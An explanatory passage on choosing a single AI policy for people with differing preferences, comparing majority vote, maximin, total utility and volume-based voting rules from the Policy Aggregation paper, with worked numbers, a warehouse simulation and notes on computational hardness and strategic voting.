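When one policy must serve everyone, the group still needs a rule for choosing it. Suppose five people must choose among policies A, B and C. Three are eager users who put a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and two are cautious users who put a weight of 0.1 on it. Each eager user values A at 0.8, B at 0.2 and C at 0.6. Each cautious user values A at 0.1, B at 0.9 and C at 0.6.

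A beats either alternative three to two in a majority vote. A maximin rule, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, selects C, because everyone gets 0.6 under C, while A leaves the cautious users with 0.1 and B leaves the eager users with 0.2.

The last column of the table shows what happens if we multiply the cautious users' utilities by ten, which does not change how they rank the options.

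| Rule | Original choice | Choice after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A | A |
| Highest total utility | C | B |
| Maximin | C | A |

Maximin now selects A, the cautious users' least favorite policy, because the larger numbers make the eager users look worse off. Only the majority vote is unaffected. Maximin and highest total utility are the two ends of the p-mean family, and with the original numbers C is best for every p between them. A portfolio for this group could therefore contain only C, and the majority would not see the option it prefers.

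Whether a rule is suitable depends on which comparisons between people we can justify. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) applies this to households that must limit how much solar power they send to the grid. If they all have identical panels and pay the same tariff, their gains are comparable and an equally weighted sum is reasonable. If they differ in ways that only they know, they need a rule that does not compare units of benefit between households.

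*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids such comparisons by adapting voting rules to all the randomized policies in a task. There are infinitely many, so nobody can list them in order. Instead, the paper measures how good a policy is for a person by the share of all policies that the person likes less. It calculates this share as a volume in the polytope of action counts used earlier to prove that the front is convex. Multiplying someone's utilities by ten doesn't change the share.

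If the assistant can mix A, B and C, the polytope is a triangle. The eager users prefer C to 67 percent of it, and the cautious users prefer C to 62.5 percent. Several voting rules can use these shares:

- **Borda count** adds up everyone's shares and selects the policy with the highest total, which is C.
- **The proportional veto core** lets any part of the group veto an equal part of the policies. The cautious users are 40 percent of the group, so they can block A, which they like least.
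- **Quantile fairness** makes the lowest share as high as possible. It selects C 98 percent of the time and B 2 percent of the time, so that everyone prefers the result to 64 percent of the policies.

Quantile fairness comes with a guarantee that any finite task has a policy that is better for each person than at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of all policies. The proof uses the policy at the polytope's center of mass. Grünbaum's theorem states that any flat cut through the center of mass of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies they like less than the central one lie on one side of such a cut. The central policy doesn't depend on people's preferences, so the algorithm looks for a policy that everyone prefers to a larger share of the others.

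However, the shares depend on how the developers describe the available actions. Suppose they list two ways of refusing, each with the same scores as B. More of the volume is now near B, and the share of policies that the cautious users like less than C falls from 62.5 to 39 percent. Quantile fairness then selects B about 29 percent of the time instead of 2 percent, although nobody's preferences have changed.

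Alamdari and colleagues compared the rules in a simulation where a program can inspect one of five warehouses at a time and people disagree about which warehouses matter. In one version, five people each care about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten people each care about a random selection. The table gives inequality as a Gini index, where lower is more equal, and the geometric mean of people's results, where higher is better.

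| Rule | Inequality, 5 people | Geometric mean, 5 people | Inequality, 10 people | Geometric mean, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Maximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The test favors the voting rules. The researchers gave each person's rewards a random scale, which affects total utility and maximin, then rescaled everyone's outcomes to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the results. They did not report how total utility and maximin would do with rewards rescaled from the start.

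Some of the rules are also hard to compute. Finding the policy that the most people consider their best is NP-hard, and so is finding one that comes reasonably close to that number of people. The warehouse task has only 243 states and six actions, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of states, actions or people will require better algorithms. Developers of a language model could instead let people vote on a short list of trained policies, but whoever draws up the list decides what the group can choose. People may also vote dishonestly, and a classic theorem shows that no reasonable voting rule can always prevent this. The researchers expect the same for votes on policies. They think cheating would be harder if the system inferred preferences from people's behavior, because people would have to act against their own interests in just the right way.
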